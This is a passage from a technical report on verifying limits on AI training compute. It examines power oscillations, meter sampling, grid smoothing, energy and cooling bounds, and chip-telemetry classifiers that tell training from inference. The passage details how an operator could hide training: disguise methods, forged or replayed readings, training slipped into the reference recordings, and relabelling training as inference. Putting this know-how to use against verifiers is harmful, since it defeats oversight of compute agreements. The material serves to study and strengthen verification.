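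For 10,000 chips, synchronization makes the power swing 100 times larger than it would be if the chips varied independently. The timing doesn't have to be perfect. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. It reports that even in synchronous training, power peaks on different chips and racks were milliseconds apart, which is far too little to blur a one-second cycle.

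The training cycle is therefore hard to detect in a single chip's power draw. Kimpson and colleagues found that it changed the draw of one A100 by only a few watts out of about 370, because a chip training alone doesn't have to wait for other chips.

People outside the site may also notice the rhythm. Ko and Zhu cite grid monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz (Hz), or one cycle a second. A utility's engineers could therefore have evidence of a very large run without help from the operator's staff.

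### How a fast meter could detect training

A real run doesn't keep perfect time. Overheating chips, congested links and other faults can lengthen its steps for seconds or hours, so a detector that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues solve this with a method that engineers developed for passive sonar and that physicists later used to search for gravitational waves:

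1. Record the power for five minutes and cut the recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, compared with the typical level across that range.
3. Find the path through successive pieces that stays on the strongest frequencies without making large jumps.
4. Score the path, and raise an alarm if the score is higher than 99% of the scores from simulated inference.

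In simulated data-center power measurements, the method detected every training run when the cadence drifted moderately and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady cadence, but only 23% after moderate drift.

A meter that gives a result every five minutes with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise almost three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined each day's results into a single test and set a limit of 0.1% on its false-alarm rate. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three alarms.

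They also tried eight ways an operator might disguise a run, and most failed almost completely. The most effective one hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but within a day the combined test still caught 87% of the runs that used it. This disguise did not slow the chips, but the model learned less from each batch, so the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result. Another version of it required 267% more computing, and the test caught all of those runs within six hours.

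This overhead would make other evidence stronger. A 10^24 FLOP training run that would normally take 290 H100s 100 days would need about 560 chips to finish in the same time at the lower overhead, and about 1,060 at the higher one. The extra chips would appear in the scheduler's totals, and some would occasionally break down. But the researchers measured the overhead by training a 30-million-parameter model on one A100, and they do not know whether it would be similar for a frontier model.

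Kimpson and colleagues' detection rates also depend on a simulation. The training half comes from Ko and Zhu, who took their figures from published studies because companies keep facility measurements private. *EasyRider* and other engineering papers support the general shape of the training half. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half themselves and did not check it against measured power. They deliberately made it noisy so that detection would not be too easy, but real inference could still contain regular patterns that they left out.

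They name several loads that might cause false alarms:

- Bulk inference, which can repeat the same sequence of computing and data transfer.
- A group of machines that only read prompts and are always busy.
- Any other program that runs in a regular loop.
- The chip's own power controls, which produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz on the A100 they measured.
- Fine-tuning or small training runs that the agreement allows.

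The power controls should matter less at a large site, because different chips' controls don't all act at the same time. Bulk inference is harder to dismiss, since an operator could declare it truthfully and still set off the alarm.

Small training runs are also harder to detect. In the simulations, the training run made up 20% to 90% of the AI load behind the meter. A run on 290 H100s would draw about 0.3 megawatts, which is 0.2% of the power of a site like Meta's and 10% of one of its main switchboards. Two levels below the switchboard, each power panel supplies up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for about four racks. The run would use more than one panel's capacity, so a meter on a panel would have a much better chance of detecting it than a meter on the cable into the site.

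The searched frequencies also leave out some real runs, because they correspond to training steps of between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. ByteDance reported steps of 6.3 seconds, and steps in Meta's largest runs took about 20 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues note that a verifier could search for slower rhythms using longer pieces of the recording. Until somebody tests this, their detection rates apply only to runs with steps of a few seconds or less.

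### What the meters at a real site record

Kimpson and colleagues found that, for training steps of about a second, a meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. The detection rate fell to 32% when they averaged over one second, and to 33% when they took one reading a second. At one reading every two seconds, the method did no better than chance. The minimum of two readings a second assumes that the meter doesn't filter out fast changes before sampling. A meter that does would need about 3.4.

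One-second averaging does so much damage because each average then covers about one complete training step. It includes one high phase and one low phase, so every reading comes out nearly the same. The fraction of a swing that remains after averaging is:

remaining fraction = |sin(π × f × τ) ÷ (π × f × τ)|

Here *f* is the number of cycles per second and τ is the averaging time in seconds. At one cycle per second, averaging over half a second leaves 64% of the swing, and averaging over a full second removes it entirely. Averaging over a minute leaves less than 1% at any frequency near one cycle per second.

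At the Meta site, which uses ordinary equipment, a metering chip inside each rack's power supply sends a reading every tenth of a second. The supply averages these readings over one second, and the monitoring system logs the result every few seconds. A separate system polls electrical and cooling equipment across the site, at best every three seconds. Both systems are too slow to follow one-second steps. Meta's engineers considered using power readings to trigger software that evens out power swings, but found that the readings came too slowly.

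The power supplies already take readings five times as often as the detector needs, but averaging removes the detail before anyone can see it. Access to the unaveraged readings might therefore be enough to detect training. A verifier would still have to trust equipment that the operator controls, which is why Kimpson and colleagues want a separate meter.

Slower training steps are easier to detect. Choukse and colleagues say the power cycle can last tens of seconds in very large jobs. Averaging over one second preserves more than 99% of the power swing in a 20-second cycle, and a reading every three seconds gives six or seven points per cycle. Meta's ordinary records could show the rhythm of its largest runs, but not that of a smaller run with one-second steps.

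| Measurement | Time between readings | Averaging time | One-second steps | 20-second steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum meter, Kimpson and colleagues | 0.5 seconds | Up to 0.5 seconds | Visible | Visible |
| Meta's rack supplies, before averaging | 0.1 seconds | Very short | Probably visible | Visible |
| Meta's rack supplies, as logged | A few seconds | 1 second | Not visible | Probably visible |
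| Meta's electrical and cooling equipment | 3 seconds at best | Not stated | Not visible | Probably visible |
| One-minute averages | 1 minute | 1 minute | Not visible | Not visible |
| Utility scheduling | 5 to 15 minutes | 5 to 15 minutes | Not visible | Not visible |

The last two columns are inferences from the averaging formula and the time between readings. Other operators may record readings more or less often than Meta does.

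Long training runs and bulk inference can both look nearly flat on a graph of power averaged over several minutes, but an engineer can still see when the load started, how large it was and when it stopped. If 10,000 chips drawing about a kilowatt each stopped for ten minutes to recover from a fault, a building that normally uses 30 megawatts would lose up to a third of its load. Power engineers would want to know why, since a sudden loss that large could also mean an electrical failure.

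Very large jobs also require some planning with the utility. According to Choukse and colleagues, utilities compare a site's planned and actual power use in intervals of 5 to 15 minutes, and may charge penalties or order cuts if the site strays too far from its plan. Whoever prepares the site's forecast would need to know roughly when a large block of chips would start work, though not what the work was.

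Meta's power software includes a program called Dimmer, which lowers the chips' power limits when electrical equipment nears its capacity. Dimmer gets job sizes from the scheduler so that it can slow small jobs before it slows large training runs. An engineer who maintains such a program could see that a very large job was running, even without access to the scheduler.

Lowering the power limits can reveal training. Ardestani and colleagues explain that if one server in a synchronous job slows down, the others have to wait for it, and their power draw falls too. Separate copies of a served model would carry on as before. An engineer who capped one rack and saw the load drop in racks on other circuits would learn that the racks were all running the same job. As with a chip failure, the engineer doesn't need a fast meter, because the effect lasts as long as the cap.

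### Smoothing that protects the grid

Power swings from training can damage equipment, so operators have good reason to reduce them. Turbine shafts and long transmission lines have natural frequencies at which small, repeated pushes can build up into large oscillations. In the production run that Choukse and colleagues describe, most of the power variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, close to some of those frequencies. They compare the risk with an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida caused an oscillation that stopped only after operators disconnected the unit. Its power varied by about 200 megawatts, and they think a large training job could produce bigger swings.

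Engineers can smooth the load in several ways. Software can give the chips useless calculations to do whenever the real work pauses. Choukse and colleagues' version slowed training by less than 5%, and the one at Meta by less than 3%. The GB200 can also keep its own draw above a minimum and limit how fast it changes. In a simulation based on the production run, these controls increased energy use by 10.5%. Batteries or similar devices can charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute, which wastes little energy but requires more equipment. When a rack's power suddenly drops by 80%, the supply in *EasyRider* makes the draw from the grid change gradually over tens of seconds.

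Smoothing a cluster's power draw could remove the signal used to detect training. Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta's software completely removed the training pulses from a region-scale cluster's power draw. However, a swing harmless to the grid may still be large enough to detect. Choukse and colleagues calculate that the GB200's built-in smoothing allows fluctuations of at least 20% of the chip's rated power. It could not, for example, keep a 100-megawatt job within a range of 10 megawatts. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated partial smoothing, removing half of the swing near the training frequency hardly affected their detector. Removing 90% or more of it at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz cut the detection rate to between 45% and 63%. They did not test the detector on smoothed power from a real cluster.

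Enough battery storage between the chips and the meter could make the load look flat, though Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this. They suggest a second meter, either between the storage and the chips or on the storage itself, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training. Choukse and colleagues think the best place for storage is inside each rack. The second meter would then have to go inside the rack too, where it would be harder for a verifier to install and protect.

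Smoothing has a legitimate purpose, so finding it at a declared training site would not be suspicious. It would be harder to explain at a site declared as serving only, since separate copies of a model don't produce large synchronized power swings. Staff who installed rack storage there, or who had to agree smoothing limits with the utility, could reasonably ask what it was for. But they might never have to install anything, because the GB200 has smoothing built in, and at Meta the person who starts a job can turn on the software version with a single setting.

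Grid protection could also give staff a better view of training runs. Choukse and colleagues recommend a safety system that monitors power across the whole data center and looks for dangerous frequencies as they appear, which is nearly the same measurement that Kimpson and colleagues propose. With such a system installed, an operator's power engineers would see the cadence of every large run unless smoothing had removed it.

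### Why energy does not give the number of operations

A meter that shows that a load is training still doesn't show how large the run is. Every operation uses energy, so it might seem that a verifier could divide the total energy by the energy per operation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show why this fails. They describe a chip's power as:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

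A power meter shows only the total, which depends on the number of operations, the energy each one uses, and overhead, including idle power and cooling. The operator controls all of these, and many operations that each use little energy can draw exactly as much power as fewer operations that each use more.

On one A100, the researchers measured between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, a 25-fold range. Most of the variation came from the number format, which changed energy use by a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two, because some values switch more transistors than others. The chip's voltage could add another factor of about 1.5, which the researchers estimated but could not measure. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power anywhere from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

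The researchers express the resulting uncertainty as a ratio:

β = largest hidden work that the energy reading cannot rule out ÷ declared capacity

Declared capacity is the number of operations the machine could do in the same period at peak speed, in the number format the operator declared. A β of 0.1 means the machine could have done hidden work equal to 10% of its declared capacity without the work being detectable from the energy total.

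In the worst case β is 1.16, even after the verifier has confirmed that the declared work took place and used a 16-bit format. The verifier has to accept any energy total that honest work could have produced, including honest work that used an unusually large amount of energy. If the declared work used little energy, the difference could power hidden work. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use an 8-bit format, in which an A100 runs twice as fast. If the hidden work also had to be 16-bit, as the researchers expect for frontier training, the worst case would be 0.66.

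The figure of 1.16 is an upper bound that assumes every uncertainty favors the cheater at once. To find out how much a real machine could hide, the researchers compared pairs of runs that used the same total energy. One run in each pair did only the declared work, and the other also did hidden work, which came to between 0.19 and 0.41 of the chip's capacity. For a verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format, the true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

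More information narrows the bound. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Upper bound on β |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work uses, from running it again on similar chips at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers the researchers tested | 0.071 |
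| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold, idle chip | 0.059 |

The bound in the second row is already hard to reach. Rerunning the work leaves the bound near 1 unless the verifier also knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and no method for checking that speed independently was ready for use. The third row depends on tests of only two arrangements of one small model's layers, and other useful work might use less energy.

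Even the lowest β would leave room for a serious breach at a large site. At peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H100s could do about 5 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. If the A100 ratios also held for H100s, a β of 0.059 would leave about 3 × 10^24 of those operations unexplained, three times the draft agreement's general limit for a training run. A β of 0.41 would leave 2 × 10^25. These are only illustrations, because Kimpson and colleagues measured A100s from a single cluster with the chips' own sensors and give no bound for a whole facility. A meter on the building's supply would also include cooling and conversion losses, which would increase the uncertainty.

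Energy readings are more useful for chips that the operator says were idle, because no declared work could explain the energy use. For these chips, the companion paper's formula gives a β of about 0.26, or about 0.05 if the hidden work used as much energy as the tested language-model layers. Full load in a hall declared idle would clearly contradict the declaration, whereas an engineer would expect that load in a hall declared busy with inference.

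### Heat and cooling water

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling system provides a second measurement of the load. Engineers can calculate the heat from the flow of water and the difference between its temperature going in and coming out:

heat = flow × specific heat × temperature rise

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of a substance by one degree Celsius, which for water is about 4,190 joules. To carry away 1 megawatt of heat with a 10-degree rise in water temperature, a cooling system needs 1,000,000 ÷ (4,190 × 10), or about 24 kilograms of water a second. An engineer can also calculate the heat output from the water's flow rate and temperature rise. If 24 kilograms a second enter a hall at 20 degrees and leave at 30, the equipment inside is giving off about a megawatt.

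This calculation could expose a falsified power record, because the cooling system still has to remove the heat. Its accuracy depends on the sensors. An error of half a degree in a rise of 10 degrees changes the answer by 5%, or 1.5 megawatts in a 30-megawatt building. The 290-chip run would produce only about 0.3 megawatts of heat, so it could go undetected unless it was in a hall that was supposed to be cold.

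Cooling data do not show the rhythm of training, because water stores heat. Suppose a 1-megawatt group of chips has a cooling loop that holds 10 tonnes of water, and the chips' power drops by 30% for a third of a second while they exchange gradients. The drop reduces the heat entering the water by about 100 kilojoules, which changes its temperature by about 0.002 degrees. At 24 kilograms a second, the water also takes about seven minutes to go round the loop, and mixing evens out the remaining variation, so sampling the temperature more often would not reveal the rhythm.

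If a long interruption kept the same chips at 0.3 megawatts, the temperature rise would settle at 3 degrees instead of 10, provided the flow stayed the same. But control systems may slow the pumps when the load falls, so engineers need the flow reading as well as the temperatures to tell what happened.

The electricity used by the cooling equipment is a poorer guide because it depends on the weather. Ardestani and colleagues tracked it for one of Meta's main switchboards over ten months of 2025. It rose in summer and sometimes exceeded the planned level for short periods. They had planned for about 300 kilowatts of cooling and other mechanical power alongside 2.7 megawatts of computing equipment, so a hot afternoon could hide a change in the computing load. Their graph also shows only the highest one-minute reading of each day. Such records help engineers decide how much cooling to install,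 but finding an undeclared run would require flow and temperature readings for each hall.

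## Whether training relabeled as inference would be noticed

Power and cooling readings can confirm that a hall is busy, but the operator can claim that it is answering users' questions. Relabeling means recording or declaring a training job as inference or other permitted work. It is harder to notice if the operator also reshapes the work to resemble inference instead of changing only the name. In reinforcement learning, there may be little to reshape, because much of the run is already inference.

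### When only the name is false

Relabeling a training job as inference takes a few seconds and doesn't change what the chips do. They still run the backward pass and update the weights. The job still exchanges gradients, saves checkpoints and usually stops when one chip fails.

Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same number of tokens. A power meter doesn't show this difference directly, because chips can run near maximum power whether they are reading prompts or training a model, though they process fewer tokens in the same time when training.

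Someone could use this difference only if they knew how many tokens the job processed. The people who charge computing costs to a company's products are the most likely to know. For example, with 10^24 FLOP, a model with 37 billion active parameters could read about 13.5 trillion tokens (10^24 ÷ (2 × 37 billion)). A genuine inference service would process fewer in the same chip time, since generating text uses the chips' arithmetic less efficiently. But it would still produce an enormous number of answers or a very large store of generated text, while a relabeled training run would produce neither.

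A snapshot of a chip's activity would not be enough to reveal training labeled as inference. Rahman and Tajdari measured how many operations an H100 performed for each byte it moved from memory in 286 setups that were not training. In 101 of them (35%), the result fell within the range for training. Processing prompts could match training almost exactly, while generating text looked quite different. The researchers therefore built software that tracks how a chip's readings change over time.

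They collected the nine basic chip readings during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of the runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. The software divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 measures for each, including averages, swings and repeating patterns. A set of 400 decision trees then voted on whether the chip was training.

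The software was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not learned from. It wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training work as training, which matters a lot at a site where honestly labeled jobs far outnumber mislabeled ones. Five-second windows worked almost as well. Accuracy was above 99% when the researchers tested the software on a chip model they had left out of its examples.

Software with unfalsified readings would therefore probably recognize training even if the operator labeled it as inference. But the study covered at most eight chips in one server. It also did not test a service with many simultaneous users, which is what the operator of a large data hall would most likely claim to be running.

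### When the operator reshapes the work

An operator that expects monitoring could also change how the training behaves. In 421 of the training runs, Rahman and Tajdari disguised the work, alternating between the roles of evader and defender for five rounds. Their 20 families of disguise belong to six broad classes:

- changing how busy the chip appears
- using less memory
- imitating other programs
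- mixing training with inference
- spreading the work over several chips
- exploiting knowledge of the detector itself.

Detection software that had not learned from any examples of disguised training caught between 0% and 96% of it in the first two rounds. Once the software had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught all the training hidden that way. A real operator might invent a new disguise, so it is more useful to test the software on disguises it has not learned from. In those tests, it caught 95.2% of the disguised training on average, excluding disguises designed with knowledge of the detector.

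Two families of disguised training runs were the hardest to detect. The software caught 87% of one and 43% of the other, which hid low-rank adaptation among a lot of inference. This light form of training leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It would be a poor way to build a frontier model from scratch, but an operator could use it to modify an existing one.

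The software detected disguises that used several chips much more often, at least 99.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this to patterns in the NVLink traffic between chips, but none of their nine readings measures that traffic, so the software must have detected its effects indirectly. This result is more relevant than the 43% figure because a run large enough to exceed most proposed caps needs hundreds or thousands of chips. However, it is based on only four kinds of multi-chip disguise, all tested inside single servers.

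Readings taken outside the chip would be harder for an operator to manipulate. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 and sampled the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not used to develop it.

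The weight update was the clearest sign of training. It comes at the end of each training step and is limited by memory speed, so the chip briefly draws less current than it does during the forward and backward passes.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. They tested the software on each disguise without first giving it examples of that disguise. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth, which again hid low-rank adaptation among inference. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in current during the weight update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The researchers chose the rule's threshold using the same recordings on which they first counted its false alarms, so it may perform worse elsewhere.

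Disguising the training also slowed it by 28% to 69%, depending on the method and the model. If a large run slowed by as much, an operator that would otherwise need 290 H100s to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would need between about 400 and 940, and the scheduler's totals would show all of them.

Most of the inference in this study consisted of processing prompts without generating text. This makes the test harder in one respect, because processing prompts is the kind of inference that most resembles training. But a real service also generates answers, and the study does not show how the software would classify that work.

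In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work that an operator was allowed to do and checked whether later recordings matched it. Unlike software that looks for training, this method doesn't need examples of training or of the disguises an operator might use. To escape notice, hidden training would have to look like that particular permitted work, which is harder than merely looking unlike training.

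The experiment used a current probe on one H200 and a small, 168-million-parameter language model. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson then hid 192 episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside permitted inference. Four ran past the end of a recording, and the monitor detected the other 188, typically within three seconds. Kimpson's count of detections includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already sounding.

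The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, which makes the result less impressive. A commercial service would also run many models under changing loads, and a verifier would need recordings of each.

The reference recordings are a weak point. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises alarms whenever that work runs, so the mistake is obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor learns to accept training. In Kimpson's tests, a small share of training in the reference recordings was enough to hide a later run completely, and the monitor raised no alarms during permitted work that would have revealed the problem. A verifier would have to supervise the recording and then run some known training to check that the monitor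 raised an alarm.

An alarm from this system also shows only that the work was undeclared. The alarm sounded almost continuously when ordinary non-AI programs ran undeclared, and it reacted the same way to training whose weight updates Kimpson discarded.

| Study | What it measured | Hardware | Main result | Hidden or disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip, once a second | Up to eight chips in one server | 98.2% accuracy | At least 99.6% caught on several chips; 43% to 87% for the hardest unseen disguises |
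| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the chip's power cable | One H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three unseen disguises; 48% to 88% for the fourth, before the extra rule |
| Kimpson | The same current, compared with recordings of permitted work | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes found |

The two studies of electrical current are preprints. Neither they nor the workshop paper tested thousands of chips working together. At that scale, synchronized drops in power and regular gradient traffic would provide further evidence of training.

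### Whether engineers would notice

None of the three studies tested people. They show that readings that engineers have, or could obtain, contain evidence of training, but an engineer would still have to look at the right readings and interpret them.

The software uses second-by-second readings and calculates far more than a person could judge by eye. Rahman and Tajdari did not test it on the averages that dashboards usually show, or on readings taken as far apart as ByteDance's. More detailed tools are too slow for routine use. Rahman and Tajdari cite one system whose measurements add 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time. Probes that measure electrical current are not standard equipment in a data center either. Engineers would have a better chance of noticing relabeled training from cruder evidence, such as a supposed user service that has no users and stops completely when one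 chip breaks.

Engineers would also need a reason to doubt the label. An engineer typically opens a job's graphs to find out why it is slow or has crashed, and uses the job's name to help diagnose the problem. If the name says inference and a restart fixes the fault, the engineer has no practical reason to investigate further. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates software that classifies workloads as ready for cooperative settings, but says it needs more development where users try to evade it. A cloud company could run such software on its customers' jobs automatically, but an operator hiding its own training would not want to install it.

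Familiarity with a workload could help or hinder engineers in noticing relabeled training, much as it did with Kimpson's monitor. Someone who has looked after a real inference service for a year would probably notice if it began writing huge files every half hour. But if the operator had labeled training as inference since the hall opened, the engineers there might have come to think that inference behaves that way. New staff who had worked with both training and inference at other companies would be more likely to see that something was wrong.

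Even an attentive engineer depends on readings that the operator's software can alter. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator could fabricate readings, or replay old ones from permitted work while the chips ran training. Ansari notes that chipmakers designed the existing performance counters to find software faults, not to resist tampering. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings. They would protect the path from the sensor to the monitoring program, sign the data sent to the verifier, and check that nobody had replaced the monitoring program.

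Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in metering for governance would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough of them were in use.

How easily an operator could forge readings depends on whether it rents or owns its machines. A cloud company can take its own readings of a customer's virtual machines, though bare-metal rental or confidential computing could block those readings. A company that owns its machines controls all the software and could change anything it reports.

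But the owner's engineers need true temperature and power readings to find failing chips. False values would send them to the wrong machines or hide real faults, so the owner would probably keep accurate readings for them and send false ones to the verifier. Anyone who maintained the monitoring system might then discover that two versions existed. They would have something more specific to report than a suspicion about a job, and an inspector could check it by comparing the verifier's data with an engineer's screen.

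Forged chip readings would also have to be consistent with the machine's measured power use. Rahman and Tajdari put a power meter on a desktop computer during 49 of their workloads, and under normal conditions the meter closely tracked the power that the AI chip reported. But some of their disguises made the computer's main processor work hard, and the whole machine then used 180 to 230 watts more than the AI chip reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more in ordinary AI and scientific work. A power engineer could see such a gap without knowing anything about the software, although it might be proportionally smaller on a server with eight much larger chips.

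### When most of the run is inference

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the inference label may be partly true. In the rollout stage, the model generates its attempts using the same serving software as a chatbot, with no backward pass. The classification methods described above would therefore correctly identify most of this stage as inference.

Several papers measure how much of a run this stage takes. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% of the running time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long. With limits of 32,000 or more, the share exceeded 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. In *EfficientRollout* (2026), the share for a 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 58% to 71% over 20 training steps. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*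 (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49% and 58% in its own tests, with shorter answers.

Most of these papers propose ways to speed up generation, so their authors have a reason to choose examples in which it is slow. Evidence from how developers divide chips in actual runs is more mixed. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes 512 H200s divided equally between generating and training, and *T1* (2026) also describes a roughly equal split. In *Maco-RL* (2026), generation used only 32 to 40 chips, alongside 64 for training. In the largest run, described in *Beam Model Technical Report*, about four fifths of the chips generated attempts.

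| Source | What the share measures | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes* | Running time, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% to 91% |
| *SortedRL* | Computing resources, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 70% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Running time, 7-billion-parameter model | 58% to 71% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Running time, shorter answers | 49% to 58% |
| *Qwen-CUA* | Chips, out of 512 | 50% |
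| *T1* | Chips | About 50% |
| *Maco-RL* | Chips, out of 96 to 104 | 33% to 38% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Chips, out of about 10,500 | 80% to 84% |

Generation can take up most of the chip time used to develop a model. Beam's main pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 135,000 chip-days. Its reinforcement learning used about 294,000 chip-days, of which roughly 234,000 to 248,000 went to generation. Inference therefore took up more than half of the chip time in these two stages, even though they produced a newly trained model.

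Staff could still find differences between this work and a service for users. Gholipour and colleagues explain that the training software has a whole batch of tasks ready at the start of each round, whereas a service must wait for users' requests. In a synchronous run, the batch isn't finished until the longest answer is. *EfficientRollout* gives an example in which 99% of the answers were complete within 30 seconds but the last one took about 123, which left the chips almost idle for three quarters of that round.

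With larger models, this pattern is slow enough to see on an ordinary dashboard. *SortedRL* cites 15 to 20 minutes for one round of generation with a 32-billion-parameter model. If the same chips then updated the weights, even five-minute averages could show them alternating between two kinds of load. The pattern largely disappears in asynchronous runs like Beam's, where the chips start on new attempts while the training software processes old ones. In those runs, repeated deliveries of new weights, which network engineers could see, would be stronger evidence than the load pattern.

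Reinforcement learning for AI agents also leaves evidence on ordinary servers. When an agent learns to write software or use a computer, the developer creates a temporary test environment, or sandbox, for each attempt. *Qwen-CUA* describes up to 2,000 running at once. Beam's developer spread its sandboxes over more than 20 clusters in four regions because it created them faster than one cluster's control software could handle. Administrators of these servers could notice the same task starting repeatedly with only slightly different outcomes. Real users would rarely produce this pattern, but an evaluation of a finished model could.

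### Bulk evaluation and synthetic data

Evaluation is probably the best cover story for the generating stage. Developers test their models on thousands of tasks, often several times each, and score the results automatically. Beam's developer used one sandbox service for reinforcement learning, evaluation and the production of training data, so an administrator might not be able to tell these uses apart by their software. But evaluation leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot explain new weights arriving after every batch. An engineer could also question why an evaluation would need thousands of chips for a month.

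Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. Generating it does not change the first model's weights, and the training may happen months later at another site. Generating a trillion tokens with a 37-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, seven times the threshold at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval for training. An engineer watching the chips would correctly see only bulk inference, and would have to find out where the text went to learn its purpose.

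Rules differ on whether this work counts as training. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines include synthetic data generation in a model's training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Developers could reasonably object that they discard much of the text they generate and often don't know in advance which model will use the rest. The draft agreement's definition of training leaves room for argument about whether it covers text generated long before any weights change.

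Some inference is even more closely tied to training without being training itself. In distillation, one model learns to imitate another, whose weights stay fixed. Beam's developer used this method to combine several specialized models. The developer also used a separate judge model that could reject attempts before the training software rewarded them. An operator could truthfully describe the judge as an inference service whose weights never changed, even though the training run depended on it.

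### What a cap on weight updates would leave to report

A cap could avoid these difficulties by counting only the computation used to update weights. That would make the rule clearer but exclude many of the chips that staff could see.

Generation takes up a larger share of chip time than of FLOP. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains once on every generated token, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. But it can take most of the chip time, because memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text.

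Suppose a reinforcement-learning run uses 10^24 FLOP, including generation, and four fifths of its chips only generate. The remaining fifth perform 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which takes about 21,000 H100-days at 40% utilization. The whole run therefore takes about 107,000 H100-days, or 1,070 chips for 100 days. A pretraining run of the same size would need only 290 chips for the same period. A capacity team would have a better chance of noticing the reinforcement-learning run because it uses more chips, although most of them would look as if they were serving a model.

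If the cap counted only weight updates, the same operator could use 290 chips for updating and about 1,150 for generation, and the run would only just reach the limit. It could add more generating chips without their counting toward the cap. Staff at a site that only generated attempts would have no breach to report. Staff at the training site would have one if the operator exceeded the limit, but they would be looking for a few hundred chips in a project that occupied well over a thousand.

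Counting generation too would close this gap, but staff would have to know what the generated text was for. The operator could help by declaring the generating and updating jobs together, with their job numbers and the model being trained. An administrator who found an undeclared group of chips sending generated text to the same training job could then report a specific omission. If the jobs were not declared together, the declaration as a whole could be false even if each job's label was accurate.

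Most proposals leave open whether training relabeled as inference would be noticed. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, and only the one by Scher and colleagues sets a numerical limit for training after pretraining, which is when reinforcement learning usually takes place.

### Whether the distinction will last

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect the difference between training and inference to last. Updating a model's weights in the usual way requires gradients, and calculating them requires a backward pass. An operator can delay this work, spread it out or surround it with inference, but cannot train the model without it. Training also needs more memory, and all the large runs described here kept separate groups of chips for training and generation. As long as developers organize their clusters this way, an engineer can identify the machines that do the training.

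Developers have a reason to stop running generation and training on separate chips, since chips assigned to one task often sit idle while they wait for the other. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system in which each chip holds both a serving program and a training program, one of them inactive. When a chip runs short of attempts to generate, it switches to training while its neighbors continue generating. *CTRL* (2026) runs both tasks at the same time on the same chips. Gholipour and colleagues also list a method that borrows idle chips from a user-facing service, so a hall that really does answer users' questions during the day could contribute to a training run at night.

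These systems are research projects, and the evidence from large runs still suggests that training and inference use separate groups of chips. But they already make it harder to give one accurate label to a chip, let alone a hall. Kimpson's monitor detected training that shared a chip with permitted inference, though only in three runs of one small model. This worked because the operator had declared no training on that chip. If an agreement allowed small training runs there, the reference recordings would have to include training, and detecting it would no longer be a sign of cheating.

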